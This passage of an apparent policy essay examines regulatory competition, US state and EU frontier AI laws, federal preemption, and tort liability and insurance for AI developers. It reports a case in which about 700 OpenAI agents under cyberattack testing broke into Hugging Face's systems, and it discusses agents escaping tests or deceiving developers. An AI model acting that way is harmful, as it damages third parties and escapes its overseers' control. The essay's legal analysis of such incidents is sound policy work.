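Later economists applied the idea to firms. In the simplest model in Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), communities compete for investment through their taxes and pollution limits. Residents earn more if they allow more pollution, but they also breathe it, and each community picks the limit that suits its residents best. This result depends on the pollution staying inside the community that allowed it.

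### Delaware and the race to the bottom

Delaware has about a million inhabitants, but roughly two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated there. Few of them have their headquarters in the state. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company's directors and its shareholders, so a company can change which state's law applies by reincorporating elsewhere, without moving any employees.

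William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called the competition between US states for incorporations a race for the bottom in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Managers have the most say over where a company incorporates, and Delaware earns fees from every company it attracts, so the state has a reason to favour managers over shareholders. Cary wanted federal minimum standards.

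Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then find it harder to raise money and be easier to take over. Roberta Romano added in *Law as a Product* (1985) that Delaware depends so heavily on incorporation fees that it can't risk disappointing the companies already incorporated there. She also found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies reincorporated.

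Studies of firm value support neither side strongly. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines found that investors valued Delaware companies more highly than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. But in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian found this advantage only among small companies, and only until 1996. Delaware law probably hasn't harmed shareholders, but it may not have helped them much recently.

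Winter's reply works only for people who can refuse to buy the shares. Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that states have little reason to protect anyone else affected by company law. A bystander harmed by an AI agent had no part in pricing the developer's shares, so even if Winter and Romano are entirely right about company law, their argument is weak support for letting developers choose their safety rules.

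Incorporation still gives a state some influence over AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general had to decide whether to object, because a Delaware charity controlled the company. She obtained a commitment that the charity's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

### The California effect

David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes competition that raises standards, which Vogel called the California effect. American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later let other states copy them. Carmakers wouldn't give up such a large market, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere, and some reason to welcome rules that imposed the same cost on their rivals.

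Anu Bradford described a similar influence in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The European Union can set standards for the world when its market is too valuable for companies to leave, its officials can enforce strict rules, customers can't easily move, and making one product for everybody is cheaper than making two.

The two theories are compatible, because Delaware and California control different things. Delaware sells a legal home, which a company can swap for another. California controls access to customers, and they stay where they are. (California's power over cars also depended on federal permission. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the permission it needed to phase out new petrol cars.)

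### What a developer can escape by moving

AI developers already choose different jurisdictions for different parts of their business. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, incorporated in Delaware, and has a large data centre complex in Texas and customers almost everywhere.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, moves its training from California to a state with no AI law. It saves $150 million a year on electricity, taxes and paperwork, and keeps selling to customers in New York and Europe.

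| Rule | What ties Larch to it | Does Larch escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits and local taxes | The site of its data centre | Yes, though the new state has its own |
| Inspection or closure of the data centre | Officials' power over the site | Yes |
| Directors' duties to shareholders | The state of incorporation | No, unless it also reincorporates |
| New York's safety disclosures and incident reports | A model that people use in New York | No |
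| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | A model on the European market | No |
| Damages for injuring someone | Often the place of the injury | Usually not |
| New York's reports on internal use | A model that Larch develops or operates in New York | Yes, for a model it keeps to itself elsewhere |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risk. A market-access rule is weakest when a model is used only internally and has no customers. The text published by the New York State Senate limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Larch could train a powerful model in its new state and use it there to build the next one, with no obligations under New York's law until the model reached New York in some form.

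California's SB 53 has no such clause, so a court might have to decide how far the law still applies to Larch. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever farmers had raised them. A state may therefore have wide power over what its residents buy, but that power is less useful for regulating a model that nobody sells.

A jurisdiction also can't use access to its customers to enforce a rule that costs a company more than those customers are worth. Suppose Larch makes $300 million a year in New York and $2 billion in Europe, and their disclosure rules cost it $20 million and $100 million respectively. Larch would obey both. But if Europe required a six-month wait before the sale of each new model, waiting everywhere would cost Larch $4 billion, while waiting only in Europe would cost at most $1 billion. Larch would therefore launch elsewhere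 first, and Europeans would be no safer from an engineered pandemic started by a customer in Brazil.

AI companies have, on a small scale, both changed their products to satisfy a regulator and withheld them from a jurisdiction. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023, then returned with the privacy notices and controls that the Italian regulator wanted. The following year, Meta decided not to release a new model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

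### Three sets of rules for the same models

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, the first of its kind in America. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows it closely. The EU's AI Act is broader and has much heavier penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
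| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | The same | All general-purpose models; a presumption of "systemic risk" above 10^25 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | Providers of systemic-risk models, whatever their revenue |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | The same, plus registration every two years | Document models; evaluate them and reduce systemic risks; secure them |
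| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

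If Larch has revenue of $20 billion a year, it would take in enough to cover New York's maximum first fine in about 26 minutes and the European maximum of $600 million in 11 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish their transparency reports, while in the EU comparable information goes to regulators. California therefore relies more on journalists, researchers and customers to notice a bad answer.

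New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the Act doesn't let the regulator refuse it because a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a spokeswoman would not explain how the state would pursue companies that ignored it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

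California and New York are testing nearly the same rules, so they provide little of the variety that supporters have in mind when they call states laboratories. New York's legislature first passed a more distinctive bill. The governor then negotiated changes that adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's example lowered New York's penalties, the opposite of the effect Vogel observed with cars. New York did keep its much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

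The two laws also share gaps. Both define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, and both count loss of control of a model only if it kills or injures someone. If one of Larch's agents escaped from a test and wrecked another company's servers, Larch would have to report it only if the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived Larch in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. Both laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents but allow civil penalties only against large ones. A start-up with plenty of computing power and little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without facing a civil penalty.

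The states can learn from some differences between their laws. Illinois requires audits under a law that takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California must review its definitions every year, while New York's regulator can write new reporting rules itself. California and New York both keep incident reports out of public records, so the states will have to share what they learn in order to compare results. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. This is one of the easier improvements available, because the RAISE Act already allows New York's regulator to pass reports to other government bodies.

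### The struggle over preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts, or overrides, some state AI laws where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

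An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can sue, withhold money and lobby. In February 2026 a White House office told Utah's Senate leader that an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits mattered, because the governor had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*.

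Congress has come closer to a compromise. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed this ban. The pair's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would instead bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

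On 19 November Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The administration's latest step is a Justice Department task force on "super intelligence", its term for AI, announced on 5 November. The task force absorbs an AI task force set up in January and will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. By early December no federal statute had displaced the state laws on frontier developers.

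The case for one national rule is partly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate in Washington on 1 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He said that some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also worries that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

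These are good objections to contradictory laws, but they apply much less to the frontier laws. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily send California the same information within 15 days. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which small businesses don't train. So far, companies subject to both laws mostly just have a second set of forms to file.

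At the same debate, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Fiefia warned that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and defended the states' right to act on fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Governor Newsom also called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed California's audit laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Some of the strongest defenders of state law therefore accept that the largest risks are better handled nationally. States are acting on those risks because the federal government hasn't. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

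A federal floor is the most attractive of these options because states could no longer compete by offering less than the minimum. But it would need a clear test of which rules are stricter. A federal deadline of seven days for reporting incidents would leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place and override California's 15-day one. The comparison would be harder if federal law required an audit every year and a state required a more thorough one every two years. Somebody would have to decide which was more protective, and companies would face years of litigation in the meantime.

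### Sandboxes and special zones

Governments can also create variety on purpose. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules for selected firms and watches what happens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one for financial technology in 2016. Cornelli and colleagues' *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered. That is good evidence that sandboxes help young firms find investors, but the result doesn't measure the effect on their customers.

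Utah has run a version for AI since 2024. Under one early agreement, a company could offer a mental-health chatbot to teenagers and would have time to correct any violations before the state penalised it. The state office in charge also studied such chatbots, and in 2025 legislators passed a law that requires the chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and restricts the sale of users' data. The state wrote what it learned into law, as Ball hopes private bodies will help governments do. But the possible damage from this kind of trial is limited, because a faulty chatbot harms its own users, a few at a time, and the state can end the trial.

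Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, went much further by letting businesses in regulated industries choose among the rules of dozens of countries or propose their own, provided they had insurance. It attracted companies offering experimental gene therapies, which suggests that some firms will go elsewhere for lighter rules. But such a zone can be fragile. Honduras's Congress repealed the law that allowed it in 2022, and Próspera's backers responded that year with a claim for nearly $11 billion. In 2024 the country's Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. None of these schemes hosted the training of a frontier model.

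### When the harm crosses the border

Tiebout's condition about spillovers fails badly for catastrophic AI risk. Let B be what a jurisdiction gains by attracting a developer with lax rules, p the added chance of a catastrophe, H the total harm, and s the share of that harm that falls on the jurisdiction's own people. If it considers only their interests, it will accept the developer when

B > s × p × H

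Suppose the developer brings $2 billion in wages and taxes, and the lax rules add a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm to the world is $5 billion, which exceeds the benefit. But a small state that would suffer 0.5% of the harm expects to lose only $25 million, and even a country that would suffer a quarter of it expects to lose $1.25 billion, so both would still gain. A jurisdiction would refuse only if it would suffer more than 40% of the harm. Moving the decision from states to the federal government therefore helps, but perhaps not enough.

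Real governments do behave somewhat like this. In *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, Hilary Sigman (2005) studied American rivers after the federal government let some states run their own water pollution programmes. She estimated that water quality was about 4% worse downstream of those states. The effect is modest, perhaps because federal law still set minimum standards and the neighbours could complain. Neighbours have less to complain about when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

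Opponents of harmonisation reply that a single global rule could be wrong everywhere. For example, the FRONTIER Act and Utah's failed bill also use the 10^26 threshold, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, none of these rules will cover them. The EU's lower threshold would cover some of them.

Banking provides a precedent. Romano, who had defended competition between the states, criticised the Basel accords on bank capital in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). The accords treated highly rated mortgage securities as very safe, which encouraged banks in many countries to hold the same assets before the 2008 crisis. She proposed letting countries depart from the common rules after a review by other countries, which would then monitor whether the departure increased risk to the global financial system.

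Her proposal would suit AI better than complete freedom or complete uniformity. A country could try its own tests or its own way of paying auditors, as long as other countries were satisfied that this didn't add to their risk. They would have to review the changes before they took effect, because withdrawing permission afterwards couldn't undo a mistake. The review would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise, a government could attract the riskiest work by asking developers not to sell the results.

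## Could liability replace a licence?

A developer can move its data centre or keep a model off the market, but it can't as easily escape lawsuits from the people it injures. Some critics of licensing would therefore rely more on the courts.

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but how much it expects to pay depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, it pays only if the victim shows that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Either rule can give the company a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of rule affects how much of a risky activity people undertake.

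Suppose each test of a new agent on a live network is worth $2 million to Larch. Proper containment costs $500,000 and cuts the expected harm to strangers from $8 million to $3 million. Under negligence, Larch pays for containment, because a careless test would cost it $8 million in damages on average. It then owes nothing for the remaining $3 million of expected harm, so it makes $1.5 million per test and runs as many as it can. Under strict liability, containment and expected damages together cost $3.5 million per test, so Larch runs none. This is the better outcome, because even a contained test leaves Larch and the strangers together $1.5 million worse off on average.

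A court could find Larch careless for running the test at all, but courts examine how someone did a thing much more often than whether it was worth doing. This matters for frontier AI because the riskiest decision may be to train or release a model at all. Strict liability can also discourage research that would help everyone, because the developer would pay for all of the harm and receive only part of the benefit.

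### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between damages and rules imposed in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does. AI developers usually know most about their own models, but Ball points out that even researchers don't fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. Government may know more about some dangers, such as what a terrorist group would need to make a pathogen. Under liability, a company acts on its own estimate of the risk. If Larch thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance when the true figure is one in a thousand, it will underestimate its expected damages by a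 factor of a thousand.

Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. It saves society an expected $500 million a year, so the company should buy it. But under strict liability, the precaution saves a company with $50 billion to lose only 0.05% of that amount, or $25 million a year. The company wouldn't buy it unless it had at least $400 billion to lose.

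Negligence does somewhat better in this example, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would treat skipping the precaution as careless, buying it would save the company its whole expected payment, 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the company would need only $200 billion in assets to make buying it worthwhile. Strict liability therefore isn't always the safer rule when a company can't pay in full.

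On paper, the largest developers now have far more than $50 billion to lose. Anthropic's expected valuation of nearly $2 trillion would cover the harm in the example. But much of such a valuation reflects expected future profits, which might vanish after a catastrophe caused by the company's own model. Weil therefore compares possible harms with what an AI company's assets would sell for if it closed, and concludes that any part of a judgment above that value has no deterrent effect.

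The threat of damages shrinks further if victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know who harmed them, the harm may take years to appear, or each of a million people may lose too little to hire a lawyer. A developer could be particularly hard to identify if its model was stolen or copied. If only a quarter of the harm leads to a successful claim, a developer expects to pay only a quarter of the damages.

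Liability usually costs less to administer than licensing, because courts act only when someone claims an injury, while an agency has to supervise everyone. The saving is small when there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

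Shavell thought that most serious risks call for both liability and regulation. For AI, liability looks well suited to a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice or an agent that deletes a company's files, where the victim knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. It looks much weaker for a catastrophe, mainly because the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

### Weil's case for strict liability

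Weil wants to make liability as strong as those limits allow. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that American courts could hold some developers strictly liable without new legislation. They already do this for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

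Weil thinks training and deploying the most advanced AI systems can meet this description. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers intend, so a serious risk remains however careful the developer is. A victim who sued for negligence would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and there may not have been one. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new precautions, or to hold back a model until they found some.

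The argument fits the doctrine fairly well, but courts have been slow to add new activities to the list. They might also object that millions of people use AI every day. Weil's side could reply that only a few companies train frontier models.

Legislators could set the liability rule themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Smaller accidents would stay under existing law, so the bill would impose strict liability only where a developer is least likely to be able to pay the damages.

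### What victims would still have to overcome

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that Larch was careless, but she would still have to prove that its model caused the harm. Suppose terrorists had a 6% chance of making a pathogen without the model and a 10% chance with it. If they used the model and succeeded, there is a 60% chance that they would have succeeded without it. A court that requires proof that the model more likely than not caused the harm would award nothing, even though the model raised the risk by two-thirds. If the model had raised the chance from 4% to 10%, the same court would award full damages. Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the added risk, but American courts do so only in a few kinds of case.

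The terrorists' own crime is a second difficulty, because courts often hold only the criminal liable unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime. Developers test their models for this sort of misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objects that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use its model. This objection is fair when the model is built into another company's product, but less persuasive when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can monitor requests.

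Contracts can also weaken liability. Customers may have to give up their right to sue, and businesses that build on a model may have to cover claims against its developer. If a small software supplier has promised to pay for injuries that Larch's model causes, Larch has less reason to prevent them, and the supplier can't retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute has proposed making such promises void. Ordinary waivers don't bind people who never agreed to them, so they are a smaller obstacle for the victims of an attack or a pandemic.

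Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Ball expects any liability regime to amount to strict liability for these open-weight models, because a developer could always have kept tighter control by not releasing the weights. The Future of Life Institute would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. This would discourage American companies from releasing dangerous models, but it would do little to deter a foreign developer with no assets an American court could seize.

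Even a successful lawsuit can take many years. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court didn't settle the punitive damages until 2008. An AI developer might release dozens of models in that time, and the people who approved the one that caused harm might be long gone. A possible judgment years away can still influence a company that expects to survive, but a slow lawsuit is a poor way to correct a mistake that competitors are already copying.

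### Ball's objections

Ball accepts that tort law can handle many harms from the use of AI reasonably well, but he objects to relying on it to govern frontier development, particularly when customers misuse a model.

Ball regards AI as a foundational technology, like electricity or the telephone. People swindled by phone can't sue the phone company. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, he argues that making a developer answer for everything its customers do would put "simply too much risk on the balance sheet for any firm". Courts generally ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, but Ball doubts that this test would limit liability much, because intelligence plays a part in everything people do. He compares the developer to someone who sells water from a spring that turns apes into intelligent humans, and asks whether the seller should answer for everything those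 humans do afterwards.

The comparison with telephones has some merit, but developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a phone company can't build phones that refuse to help a swindler. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history therefore supports replacing liability with public rules at least as much as it supports his voluntary certificates.

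His other objections concern the courts. Victims tend to sue the party with the most money, which may not be the one most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest target. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would also write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months while China is competing hard.

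Strict liability, which Weil favours, would partly answer the complaint about expertise. A jury would have to decide whether the model caused the harm, but not what a careful developer would have done. Weil also objects to Ball's proposed safe harbour. He argues that liability gives a company reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, whereas a legal shield gives it reason to do only what earns the shield. He isn't worried if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford insurance for its practices, since he thinks insurance prices should discourage practices that are too risky.

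Weil and Ball may be closer on customer misuse than they appear. A statement published by the Rhode Island General Assembly quotes Weil's support for a "balanced, innovation-friendly" 2025 bill that would make developers liable to people who weren't using the AI, unless the user had caused the harm intentionally or negligently. Ball would let victims sue a developer whose model escaped from a test. Both would therefore keep liability for an AI system that goes wrong on its own. Their larger disagreement is over whether courts should govern the industry while it is changing so fast.

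Weil has a weaker answer to the deep-pockets problem. Strict liability would give plaintiffs even more reason to look for a rich developer somewhere in the chain. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let them collect the full damages from one developer, which would then have to recover what it could from the others.

### Where the law stands

American legislators have proposed several liability rules for AI. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Senator Marsha Blackburn has drafted a broader bill (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill about hacking (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan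 Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

A Rhode Island Senate committee held for further study one version of the bill that Weil supported, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Legislators introduced a similar House bill the following year. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

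| Proposal | Main rule | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers are liable for defective design, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects; waivers are unenforceable | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Blackburn's draft | Similar claims; if a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, each can owe the full damages | Released as a draft in March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers are liable for hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could do it and lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced in October 2026 |
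| CLAIM Act | Third parties can sue developers more easily | Released as a draft in October 2026 |
| Rhode Island bill | Developers are strictly liable to non-users, unless the user was at fault or the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job | Held for further study in 2025; new version in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers aren't liable for critical harms if they weren't reckless and published safety reports | Introduced in February 2026 |

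The Illinois bill and the Future of Life Institute's model bill both single out harms of at least $1 billion, but they treat them in opposite ways. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages if its AI killed five people but nothing if it killed 500. The bill would therefore remove the threat of damages where the potential harm is greatest, though its supporters can argue that it is useful to make publishing safety reports a condition of this protection.

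The Trump administration says it can use the laws it has. According to Baker Botts, the White House's Super Intelligence Force is considering whether and how existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable. Trump created it on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes its head, Jay Clayton, telling developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Courts don't have to follow this statement of policy. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts have doubts about the plan because legislators didn't write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

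The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and lets courts presume a defect if a manufacturer withholds evidence. But only individuals can claim under it, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Other claims fall under national laws, which are mostly based on fault.

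Courts have decided very little about AI developers' liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product liability claim over a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as evidence that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury reached a verdict. The developer, Character.AI, has since filed for bankruptcy, according to The News International. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Georgia judge found, among other things, that the host hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent.

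### Who could sue over Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks when about 700 of its agents got into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is an easy case for liability on most of Shavell's tests, because Hugging Face knows who did it, and OpenAI has admitted what happened and can afford to pay.

Hugging Face has the clearest claim. It could sue for negligence if OpenAI failed to contain the agents properly. California's computer crime law also lets the owner of a computer system sue someone who knowingly enters it without permission and causes a loss. Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But a developer can still argue that it took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable, according to Humanoid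 Liability, a website about such laws.

Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" could be the hardest part of a computer crime claim, because no employee seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. A court would have to decide whether it is enough that OpenAI knew how its agents were behaving. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make this easier because its test is whether the developer had reason to know that its agents could hack, and OpenAI was testing them for that skill.

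Hugging Face's customers would find it harder to recover their losses. Those whose data the agents took or damaged might have a claim, but a customer that only lost business while the service was down probably wouldn't. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a gas company whose leak had driven away their customers.

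Hugging Face itself chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A payment of that size might make OpenAI more careful, but it wouldn't give other developers a ruling on what the law requires. If a well-known technology company lacks the time and resources to sue over such a clear case, smaller victims of less obvious attacks probably won't sue either.

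The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI, as "both the developer and deployer of the AI", is responsible under the computer crime law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

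The agents didn't attack LASST, so it has to show that it has the right to sue. It relies on California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's argument that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. This argument might succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Public prosecutors can use the same law without showing any loss of their own, which gives the state an advantage in cases like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November.

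LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change development practices that LASST considers unsafe. If LASST wins, a judge would have to decide which practices are unsafe and whether OpenAI had changed them, which is much of what a licensing agency would do.

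## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

A company that fears lawsuits can buy liability insurance, which covers the damages it owes. The insurer then has a reason to prevent harm, and it can act long before a court would. But the company has less to lose from an accident when the insurer pays for it. This problem is called moral hazard, and an insurer must overcome it to make the company safer.

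Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, could spend $10 million a year on better containment of its agents and cut the damages it expects to pay from $40 million to $15 million. Without insurance, Larch pays for the containment and comes out $15 million ahead. If an insurer covers all the damages for a fixed premium, the containment saves Larch nothing, so Larch doesn't pay for it.

Insurers have several tools to prevent this:

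| Tool | What the insurer does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | Makes Larch pay part of each claim | Very little |
| Risk-based premium | Charges $25 million less if Larch contains its agents | How much containment reduces claims |
| Condition of cover | Refuses a claim if Larch had switched the containment off | Whether Larch kept its promise |
| Inspection | Sends engineers to test the containment | What to look for |
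| Research | Pays for work on better containment | Which faults cause the most claims |
| Refusal | Declines to cover Larch | Whether Larch is too dangerous at any price it would pay |

The deductible requires the least knowledge from the insurer, but it may not be enough. If Larch had to pay a fifth of every claim, containment would save it only $5 million a year, half of what containment costs. The other tools depend on the insurer understanding Larch's work.

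Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance does the most good where companies would otherwise take too little care. A company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or whose founders are overconfident, would skip the containment even without insurance. Insurance can't make such a company much more careless, but an insurer might make it more careful. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but he did this research before he joined.

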